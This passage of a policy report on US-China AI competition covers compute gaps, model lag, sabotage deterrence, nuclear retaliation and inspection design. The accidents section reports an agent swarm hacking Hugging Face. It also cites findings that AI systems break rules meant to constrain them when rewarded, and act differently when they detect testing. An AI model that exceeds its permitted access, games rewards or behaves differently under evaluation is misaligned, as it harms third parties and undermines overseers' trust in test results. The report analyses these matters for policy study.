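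After that, the processors become the main problem. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of each chip by late 2028, mostly by fitting more silicon into each package. Its manufacturer cannot shrink the transistors much further without foreign machines. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and it has access to denser transistors. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

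These figures compare two companies rather than two countries. Nvidia sells worldwide, Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and China has chipmakers besides Huawei. H100-equivalents also leave out memory speed, networking and software. Huawei links 384 chips into one system where Nvidia links 72, and the two companies may offer similar value for money on work limited by memory speed, but Huawei's software is less mature. None of these factors comes close to closing a gap of 25 to one, although a large change in export controls could.

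Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents as of August 2026, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. It uses satellite pictures to work out the power supply from the cooling equipment and to look for blurring that shows the fans are turning. It infers the types of chip partly from company statements, and one site cannot represent a whole country.

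Yet Horinger is large enough to follow the frontier. GPT-5 took around 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, according to a figure that Epoch AI labels speculative. Horinger's theoretical peak is about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If its chips worked together as one cluster and achieved 30 per cent of that speed, they could perform as many operations as GPT-5's training took in about 32 days. GPT-5 is 16 months old, though, and a company also needs compute for experiments and for its customers.

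Developers that follow the leader can often manage with less computing power. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with an estimated 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a sixteenth of the figure for GPT-5. The model scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Followers know which methods have already worked and may be able to learn from the leader's outputs, so they can avoid much of the trial and error.

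### Models that outsiders cannot test

All the model comparisons above use models that companies have chosen to show. If American companies keep a new model private for *h*<sub>US</sub> months after it is ready, and Chinese companies keep theirs for *h*<sub>CN</sub> months, then

true lag = public lag + *h*<sub>US</sub> − *h*<sub>CN</sub>.

Public release dates can understate the gap by months, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic's staff had the model from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it for limited use on 7 April. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has about the same Epoch score, on 9 June, 105 days after staff got Mythos Preview. If a Chinese company releases its models two weeks after finishing them, a three-month lag between public releases would then mean a true lag of six months.

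*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* (2026), a comment on an online forum, reached a similar result in the spring. It put Kimi K2.6 less than two months behind Claude Opus 4.6, but the lag grew to about six months when it counted Mythos. That assumes Moonshot had no better unreleased model, which nobody outside the company knows. Anthropic also had unusual reasons to hold back Mythos, given its hacking skills, and scaling01 warns that the version Anthropic's staff used in February may not have been finished. Three months is therefore probably near the upper end of what secrecy adds, but it is as large as many of the estimates in the table.

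### What a month is worth

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, so a seven-month lag now represents a gap in ability nearly twice as large as it did in 2023. The pace may have risen again this year. The average four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 corresponds to eight points on the index, and at 14 points a year American models would have needed almost seven months to gain that much. One or two exceptional releases could explain the difference.

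If China followed the American path exactly six months behind, and that path rose by 14 points in the first year, 28 in the second and 56 in the third, the gap in ability would grow from about 7 points at the end of the first year to 14 and then 28, even though the lag stayed the same. This may be why The Decoder, a technology news site, described CAISI's results as a widening gap, while CAISI itself wrote of a fairly steady lead of about eight months.

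AI-assisted research could produce this kind of acceleration, and Amodei argued in his September essay that it already has. It would also make compute more important, because the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on how many chips it has. With seven times China's chips, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model.

Extra researchers tend to get in one another's way. If the speed of research therefore grows only with the square root of their number, the United States would advance about 2.7 times as fast as China. In one year, China would make only as much progress as the United States makes in four and a half months, so a six-month lag would grow to 13 and a half months. Better American models would widen the lag further.

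This calculation leaves out copying, which has mattered a great deal so far. The American advantage in compute is not new, so the simple model would have predicted a growing lag since 2023, but the lag seems to have stayed level or shrunk. That could change if AI systems come to do most of the research and companies keep their methods and best models to themselves, because China would have less to copy. Daley's question of whether a lead can last therefore depends largely on how quickly China could still learn from American work under those conditions.

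The measurements so far mostly show how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A government worried about a decisive lead would rather know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In July scaling01 used the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies to estimate this forward-looking gap at between eight and a half and nine months, compared with a backward-looking gap of about five. Its central estimate was that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the June frontier on British cyber tests about two months before that, so the forecast date was probably a little too late, at least for cyber.

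### Power, use and factories

China may be ahead in some other things AI needs, such as electricity. *US vs China*, an unsigned website, argues from official energy statistics that a shortage of electricity limits how much compute the United States can add, while China builds generating capacity much faster. The claim is plausible, though the source is weak. For now, however, China is short of chips rather than power. Cheap electricity helps it run less efficient chips, and would matter far more if Huawei solved its memory problem or Chinese companies could buy chips freely abroad.

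Chinese models are also popular with programmers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model over 30 days in September and October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Another Chinese model came third. OpenRouter's customers can switch easily and probably care about price, so its figures are weak evidence about the wider market. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

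Fortune reports that China leads the world in AI patents and publications and installs more industrial robots than the United States. If Bauschard is right that a country's strength depends on how widely it uses AI, these advantages help offset the American lead. They would help China most in a long contest, where factories have time to adopt each new model, and less if a few months of automated research decided the outcome.

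### Whether this resembles parity

The Arena scores are the least useful of these measurements for a treaty. Two others are directly relevant to whether China's lag would stay shorter than the time the United States would need to make its lead permanent. The first is the projected gap, counting unreleased models, in the skills most likely to produce a decisive lead, above all AI research and cyber operations. The second is the amount of compute each country could put into one frontier project while the agreement is in force. Compute is easier to check and changes more slowly, so it is the better guide to the future.

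On present evidence, the United States and China are roughly level in released models but far apart in compute. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, a slightly larger lead than it has in nuclear warheads, and Beijing has long cited the warhead gap as a reason to stay out of arms talks. Under SALT I each side was ahead in something, so each government could see what it was getting in return for accepting the other's advantage. In AI the United States is ahead in both models and chips. China's strengths in electric power, manufacturing and adoption might compensate, but there is no agreed way to weigh them against data centres.

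The two countries could still have the kind of parity that matters here. If no lead of six months or so can become permanent, a country that reliably stays within six months of its rival is in a tolerable position, even if the rival has far more chips. China did not stay that close from 2023 to 2025, when its lag averaged seven months and at one point reached 14. Most of the evidence from the second half of 2026 puts it within six months, at least for released models. It is uncertain whether China can stay there through 2028, because Huawei's output may fall as a share of Nvidia's and AI will be doing more of the research. The two governments could also enter talks with quite different ideas of who is ahead and for how long, since an American government that trusted the compute figures would expect its lead to grow, while a Chinese government that trusted the model scores would expect to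 catch up.

Better data could narrow the disagreement. The most valuable data would be the dates when companies in both countries first had a model at a given level, released or not, as measured by private tests that both governments trusted. A joint test set with questions from each country would address the main objection to CAISI's results. The case for parity would be much stronger if the true lag stayed under four months for a year or two while American companies automated more of their research. A lag that grew past a year would be good evidence against parity.

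The largest unknown about compute is how much Chinese companies use, including what they rent abroad, and how much of that goes to training frontier models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers, or a similar measure. Such records would show whether the ratio is closer to three to one or seven to one, but they would not cover data centres inside China, for which only the Chinese government or Chinese companies could supply figures. The two governments would therefore expect to exchange much of the evidence needed to establish parity only after agreeing to inspections.

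## Whether each side could still harm the other, whoever leads

A country that trails in AI may not need to catch up if it can still do the leader unacceptable harm. Nuclear weapons give both China and the United States that ability today, and probably will for as long as any early AI agreement lasts. Four other possible sources of harm come from AI or the industry behind it: sabotage of a rival's projects, accidents that cross borders, AI-aided cyberattacks, and the loss of chips from Taiwan. To play the role that second-strike forces played in the Cold War, one of these would have to threaten both countries, remain a threat as the leader advanced, and influence both governments' decisions. None of the four yet meets all three conditions.

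### Sabotage of a rival's AI projects

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), rests on the expectation that rivals would wreck any country's attempt to build superintelligence alone. The argument runs as follows:

1. One country hands its AI research over entirely to AI systems. Hendrycks calls this an intelligence recursion and gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. It could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or end with nobody in control.
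2. Rivals notice in time, because the process would probably take months.
3. They interfere, starting with covert sabotage and moving if necessary to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and threats against targets unconnected with AI. Each stage gives the leading country a chance to stop.
4. A country that foresees all this does not begin.
5. Rivals use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency, including inspection, so that they need not rely on spies alone when deciding whether to attack.

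Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier AI projects are easy to damage. They say the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

Detection may be the hardest part. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals cannot watch each other's progress as reliably as the theory requires. David Abecassis gives some of the reasons in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). A model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at AI research, so there may be no separate project for a spy to find. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will do, and they can make a finished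 model more capable with further training and tools. AI also takes over research gradually, which lets a government advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

Abecassis also finds the argument circular. A country needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it is supposed to win those inspections by making the threat. To avoid this, he thinks, the country would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, and the other government would have good reason to resist such blackmail. Satellites weaken this objection somewhat, since they can already find large data centres. Abecassis would prefer to draw the line that early, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute, though this would forbid much more than superintelligence.

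Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, while outsiders might not notice a company automating the last tenth of its research.

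Sabotage may also do too little damage. Engineers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore the last good copy if someone interferes. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue at a slower pace.

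A loss of 11 per cent would cut a seven-to-one American lead in compute to about 6.2 to one. To draw level, China would have to disable 86 per cent of American AI compute without losing any of its own. An attacker could achieve more by hitting only the sites that train frontier models, but most American AI compute serves other purposes, and the government could turn some of it over to a project that had lost its data centre. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an earlier judgement, made with two colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

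The RAND critics also question the incentive. A country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, which is roughly what sabotage would cost it. Let *q* be the chance that the project survives, *V* the value of success and *c* the cost of trying. A government that cares only about the average outcome gains by trying when

*qV* > *c*.

If success is worth 50 times the cost, *c*, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works at least 98 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country expecting sabotage must spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research and reveals its intentions. That raises *c*, but doubling *c* lowers the threshold only to 96 per cent. A threat of wider war would raise *c* much further, though the rival might not believe the threat. Abecassis concedes that leaders who dislike risk may hold back even when the chance of successful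 sabotage is well below the threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would be useful even if it did not stop superintelligence altogether and only pushed a determined rival towards safer methods, such as keeping people in charge of research. This claim is easier to believe than one of full deterrence, but such a threat is a much weaker counterpart to a retaliatory missile force.

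Physical attacks could start a war. Mazarr and his colleagues foresaw "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's laboratories for signs of danger that it could easily misread. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They add that a government might still risk war if it saw a decisive lead coming, as the United States risked war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

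An attack on a nuclear power's territory does not always lead to nuclear war. Ferguson describes Ukrainian drones, some able to fly 1,000 miles, steadily degrading Russia's oil industry and other strategic assets, and Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in response. But Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion, while China or the United States would be starting a war to stop an AI system.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. They compare sabotage with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, since nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their theory relies on pre-emption and think the nuclear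 comparison is an unhelpful test. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone looking for a counterpart to mutual vulnerability, because a government with a second-strike force can wait rather than strike first.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney assigns rough probabilities to the steps of the argument, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The combined probability is about 25 per cent, which might worry an American president but is far from what McNamara meant by "assured". These estimates are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney had earlier co-written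 a sceptical essay.

Even if the threat works now, it may not keep working. Companies could spread training across many sites or move it into hardened buildings, and better surveillance could expose covert saboteurs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Some American strategists want to reduce their country's exposure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of it.

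Ordinary security also weakens MAIM, because measures that keep out thieves keep out saboteurs too. Delaney points out that a supporter of the standoff should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, but not the highest level of cybersecurity. Few American companies or officials are likely to accept that advice while they accuse Chinese firms of copying their models.

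It is also doubtful that either government thinks in these terms. Mazarr finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, questions whether states would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, so the means to act could exist before any leader adopts the theory. That may be true, but the threat cannot restrain a president who has not thought about it. Rendall and colleagues note that in September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States would stay in the lead.

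### Accidents that cross borders

In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). This appears to be the attack that Amodei described in his September essay. Ferguson notes that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models and data sets from many countries, so an American company's agents had broken into a service that developers in China and elsewhere also rely on.

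Rendall and colleagues cite reports on that case by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR, and a separate incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns a reward in training. They also warn that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Clean test records from either country's laboratories should therefore reassure the other country's government only to a limited extent.

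Each country could harm the other, though not equally. All the known 2026 cases these sources describe involved Western companies or testers. A more capable system can probably do more damage if it escapes control, so China currently has more to fear from an American accident than the United States does from a Chinese one. The difference may be small for hacking, because Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on British tests as Anthropic's best model of June, and a Chinese company could lose control of a swarm built on it.

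Progress in AI may not remove this vulnerability, and may increase it. RAND's Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging incidents could become persistent in a world that connects AI agents to its economic and technical systems. A leading country that learned to control its own AI reliably would still be exposed to a trailing country that had not.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, similarly argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that neither country has an interest in the other losing control of its AI entirely. He also thinks both might benefit from a minimum level of security at the five to ten most capable projects, to keep models away from terrorists and small states. MAIM requires those projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. The two governments would find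 it hard to secure the projects and keep them vulnerable at the same time, and securing them seems more likely to win support in both countries.

However, experts disagree widely about how bad an accident could be. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. A government that sides with the other 60 per cent may accept accidents as part of progress. It may also expect to avoid them by being more careful than its rival, and so see the shared danger as a reason to develop advanced AI first.

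Accidents have come closest of the four dangers to official recognition. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system would acknowledge "the existence of shared vulnerabilities" without requiring trust first. It would let each government warn the other when something has gone wrong, but would not commit either side to hold back.

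### AI-aided cyberattack

A deliberate attack can serve as a threat, unlike an accident. Either country could use AI to find flaws in the software that runs the other's power grid, banks or government offices. The trailing country has tools similar to those the leader had a few months earlier, so for now each can threaten the other.

The lag still matters because an attacker needs flaws that the defender has not fixed. A leader that runs its newest model on its own software can find many of the flaws that the follower's models could find several months later. If repairs took two months and the lag were five, the follower would often find the flaws already fixed. If repairs took two years, as they might at a water company with old equipment, the follower would lose almost nothing by being behind. Whether the threat lasts may therefore depend more on how quickly the leader's institutions update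 their software than on which country has the better model.

New connections could keep infrastructure vulnerable even if repairs speed up. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), Rhodium Group expects the sensors, small devices and AI models wired into critical infrastructure to give attackers many more ways in. It calls this exposure a "shared, credible risk", meaning one shared by the United States and its allies, and uses it to argue for trusted network standards and a market without China. Governments that recognise such a vulnerability may try to separate their networks, which would reduce the other side's ability to harm them.

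Secrecy makes cyberattacks poor deterrents. Rendall and colleagues worry that one side could enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. Both might then expect to win. The side with access could correct its rival's mistake only by revealing that access, which the rival could then shut off.

The United States has no national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of its AI, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls a significant gap. The agenda proposes a detailed secret policy and a shorter public statement, backed by responses such as sanctions. The public statement would show that Washington takes the threat seriously, but it would aim to protect American projects and would not promise to leave Chinese ones alone.

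### Dependence on Taiwanese chips

A war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt both countries but do more damage to China's economy. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It modelled a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The figure therefore covers chips throughout the economy, including those in cars and phones as well as data centres.

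In frontier AI the imbalance probably runs the other way. Most advanced AI chips come from American designers such as Nvidia, which rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while Huawei relies mainly on a Chinese manufacturer. If the factories in Taiwan stopped, the United States would lose much more new compute than China. This would slow the growth of the American lead but not quickly remove it, because the United States would keep the chips it already had. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a seven-to-one ratio implies about 14 million in the United States. If American supply stopped completely and China added 880,000 a year, Huawei's expected output for 2026, China would need more than 13 years to catch up.

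Deliberately carrying out this threat would do China serious harm, since its own industries would suffer more. A Chinese government that already expected to lose everything might disregard that harm. The United States can restrict China's chip supply without a war and already does so through export controls. Dependence on Taiwan therefore gives both governments a reason to avoid war over the island, but it does not give China a convincing way to punish an American bid for dominance in AI.

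Both governments clearly believe they are vulnerable, because they are spending money to change that. Brookings (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. The United States subsidises factories at home. Neither effort will be finished soon. The ABM Treaty preserved a vulnerability, but no one has proposed a similar agreement committing China and the United States to keep buying their chips from Taiwan.

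### Nuclear retaliation

China's nuclear forces do not depend on its rank in AI. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. It would once have been almost helpless against a determined great power, but its nuclear weapons now make an invasion very dangerous. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where strength and skill decide the result, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in risk. A country that is behind in AI can still compete in such a crisis by accepting more risk.

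The country leading in AI could escape this position only by destroying its rival's weapons before launch or by stopping nearly all of them afterwards. Fearon thinks neither is likely. To disarm a country with a varied force, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, hidden bombers and buried weapons, and destroy them at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions.

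Destroying every target becomes harder as the number of targets grows. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each launcher, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one survives.

A shared weakness would help the attacker, because the attempts would no longer be independent. The most obvious one is the system through which leaders give orders to their forces. Fearon recommends thoroughly disconnecting it from other networks. He also notes that a cyberattack would disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The weapons themselves have few weaknesses to exploit. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the first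 nuclear bombs contained no computing equipment, and that missiles can fly using technology known in the 1950s.

Physical limits also protect the launchers. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, accepts that AI could combine data from many sensors to look for submarines and recognise how mobile missiles move. But the ocean is vast and noisy, and an attacker would have to find every submarine at once. On land, a defender can protect its missiles with decoys, tunnels and camouflage, move them at night, or attack the satellites searching for them.

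The opposing case rests on future advances. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers, warns that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could change what a disarming attack can achieve. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale describes how several advances could work together. Better detection would locate submarines and mobile launchers, more accurate missiles would kill fewer civilians and so make an attack easier for politicians to approve, and missile defence would make it tolerable if the attack missed a few weapons.

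A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of China's estimated 620 warheads would leave 31, and defences that stopped 90 per cent of a full retaliation would let through 62. Used together, they would let through about three, so neither advance has to be perfect to reduce retaliation to a few warheads. Three warheads could still destroy three cities, which most leaders would find unacceptable. By McNamara's standard of 400 arriving weapons, however, China would need 65 per cent of its arsenal to survive and get through. Whether China has a reliable deterrent today therefore depends partly on how much damage one thinks is enough to deter an attack.

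The defender can also respond. Fearon notes that America's missile defences and its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. A worried state could also hide weapons in the sea or smuggle them into its rival's territory. These measures might restore deterrence, but some would themselves be frightening, and none would be easy to inspect.

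Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle the matter by listing what a superintelligence could not do. They compare people who try this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection, arguing that if one allows AI any ability consistent with physics, no policy can be shown to work. Both points are fair, but Fearon's is more useful for an agreement expected to last a few years. A government that discovered how to track submarines would still have to build the sensors and missiles, train people to use them, and then trust the weapons in an attack it could not test. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position, arguing that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

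Mutual nuclear vulnerability is thus likely to outlast any AI lead measured in months. It is less equal than in the late Cold War, because the United States, which leads in AI, also has about six times as many warheads as China. Progress in detection or missile defence would endanger China's deterrent long before America's. China already suspects the United States of trying to undermine that deterrent, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fear of a first strike can make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

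If China's deterrent survives, it limits what the United States could gain from an AI lead. Nuclear weapons would make invading China or forcing it to surrender extremely dangerous, though they would not protect it from economic decline or from a cyberattack too small to justify nuclear retaliation. This weakens Daley's reason for expecting the leader to refuse monitoring, since the leader would lose less by giving its rival early warning if the lead could never have become decisive. A surviving deterrent still does not give either government a positive reason to let inspectors into a data centre.

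### Signs that a vulnerability had become lasting and accepted

Cold War governments could show a second-strike force without weakening it. Each side could count the other's submarines in port by satellite but could not easily find them at sea. American and Soviet leaders did not fully accept their vulnerability. Mazarr recalls that both sides experimented with weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but he thinks their senior leaders always recognised that a large nuclear strike would be futile. An AI counterpart to the second-strike force would need to be similarly hard to remove and to dismiss.

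| Source of harm | Who is more exposed now | What could reduce it | Evidence that it was lasting and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of AI projects | Unclear | Hardened or dispersed data centres | Both governments agree to leave projects exposed |
| Accidents | Probably China, since the strongest models are American | Reliable control of AI in both countries | Each government reports its own serious incidents |
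| Cyberattack | Unclear | Faster repair, separate networks | Attacks keep succeeding against systems that use the newest AI for defence |
| Taiwanese chips | China's economy, but American AI | New factories elsewhere | Both remain dependent after years of spending |
| Nuclear retaliation | China, with the smaller arsenal | Tracking submarines, missile defence | China stays confident of retaliation as American AI improves |

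The most useful measurement of sabotage would be how long it delays a project. Delaney sets his threshold at six months, about the upper end of China's recent lag in released models. If an attack delayed a well-protected project by that long, and later attacks did the same after the owner had improved its defences, a trailing country would have good grounds to rely on sabotage. One successful attack on a careless laboratory would mainly lead other laboratories to improve their security.

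If a government agreed to limit its own defences, that would be good evidence that it accepted its vulnerability. Governments risk little by saying they fear sabotage or accidents, but the ABM Treaty required each side to leave its own cities open to attack. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an agreement to keep frontier data centres few, large and above ground. American and Chinese policy would have to change a great deal before either government signed one.

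China's behaviour would be the best available evidence of whether it still trusted its nuclear deterrent to survive an attack, because neither country would announce that it had learned to track the other's submarines. If Beijing began to fear a disarming strike, it might put more warheads on alert, spread them more widely or prepare to launch on the first warning of an attack. These changes could have other causes, such as a crisis over Taiwan, but a change soon after a visible American advance in detection or missile defence would be stronger evidence of this fear than steady growth in the arsenal.

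Acceptance may come only after a serious scare. Brundage points out that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, although the danger had been clear for years. The Hugging Face hack was much less frightening, and it was followed by a proposal for an alert system rather than for a limit on what either country may build.

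## Equal inspection rights over unequal facilities

The United States and China could write identical inspection rules for their unequal AI industries, but the rules would affect each country differently. This is because the two countries differ in how many sites they have, how much outsiders already know about those sites, and what each government would least like a rival to find there. These differences are larger than the one at Votkinsk, which American and Soviet negotiators settled by also opening the factory at Magna.

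### Ten visits each

In a hypothetical agreement, the United States declares 40 AI sites, China declares ten, and each side may make ten visits a year. American inspectors can visit every Chinese site each year, so they are certain to visit any that is breaking the rules. If one American site is breaking the rules and Chinese inspectors choose ten sites at random each year, they have a 25 per cent chance of visiting it in a given year and a 58 per cent chance of visiting it at least once in three years.

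The imbalance looks worse when measured by compute. Suppose the United States has seven times as much compute as China, which is roughly the real ratio, and each country spreads its chips evenly over its sites. The 30 American sites that Chinese inspectors don't inspect in a given year would hold more than five times as much compute as all ten Chinese sites combined.

In practice the gap might be smaller. Data centres vary greatly in size, and if the ten largest American sites held 70 per cent of American compute, Chinese inspectors could cover that much by going to those ten, although the United States would soon learn that nobody visited the others. A large banned project might also need several sites. If the United States spread one over four of its 40, the chance that ten random visits would miss all four is

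(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30,

so China would have a 70 per cent chance of reaching at least one.

Negotiators could also divide the visits differently. The table keeps the same invented sites and a total of 20 visits a year.

| How the 20 visits are divided | Visits to US sites | Visits to Chinese sites | US sites seen | Chinese sites seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally by country | 10 | 10 | 25% | 100% |
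| By number of sites | 16 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| By share of compute | 17.5 | 2.5 | 44% | 25% |

A government can game each rule. Under equal quotas by country, which INF and START used, it can make visits to each site less frequent by declaring more sites. Under a quota by site, it can reduce the number of visits it receives by listing several neighbouring buildings as one. A quota by compute tracks what matters most, but the two governments would have to agree on how much compute each had before the inspections that were supposed to establish it, and a country that hid chips would receive fewer visits.

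The quota by site seems the best of the three. It gives both sides the same chance of detecting a violation at a single site, and each can roughly check the other's list of large buildings by satellite. Negotiators could also write it as one rule for both parties, such as a right to visit 40 per cent of the other's declared sites. But it would still bring four Chinese inspection teams to the United States for every American team that went to China, and senators who remembered the Jackson amendment might object that this was unequal.

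All of this assumes that a visit reveals cheating. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. If a visit exposed a banned training run one time in ten, equal quotas would give the United States a 10 per cent chance each year of catching a Chinese offender, and China a 2.5 per cent chance of catching an American one. Both chances are too low to deter much, so better inspection tools would help both sides more than a fairer quota would.

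### Open and closed models

Anyone can download the weights of many leading Chinese models and test them without asking Beijing. CAISI and UK AISI have done so with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The strongest American models are closed, so outsiders can at most send them requests and study the answers. The United States therefore already has some of the information that treaty inspectors would collect, and China would gain more from a rule that opened both countries' models to inspection.

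Weights show how large a model is and what it can do, but they do not directly show how much compute the developer used or whether it is keeping back a better model. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips, which American export rules restrict, in Chinese models. If the method is reliable, a company that publishes a model may also unintentionally reveal evidence about its hardware, which would give Chinese companies a reason to publish less.

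American companies are hard to check even from inside the United States. Brundage and colleagues (2026) find that outsiders lack reliable ways to verify leading developers' claims about safety and security. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines the first year of California's frontier AI law, which relies largely on what companies disclose. A United Nations brief (2025) observes that the European Union, the United States and China all have rules or initiatives that make developers report on their own systems, and that such reports do not replace outside checks. A treaty could therefore require an American company to show Chinese inspectors things it has never had to show its own government.

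Private ownership complicates this further. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Washington signed a treaty, these companies and their customers would be subject to the inspections, and each would worry about its competitors as well as China. Ownership doesn't clearly separate the two countries, since DeepSeek and Moonshot are also companies, but Beijing can probably compel its companies to cooperate more easily than Washington can.

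Releasing models openly makes some rules easier to check and others harder. Inspectors could easily check whether open Chinese models comply with a rule about what companies may release, because the evidence would be public. But once thousands of people have copies of a model, no inspector can find out who is running it, and the developer cannot withdraw it. A rule about how people may use a dangerous model would therefore be much easier to check at the few American companies that keep their models on their own machines.

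### Smuggled chips in a Chinese declaration

A complete list of China's AI chips would include many that American export controls should have kept out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of it most of China's compute would be smuggled.

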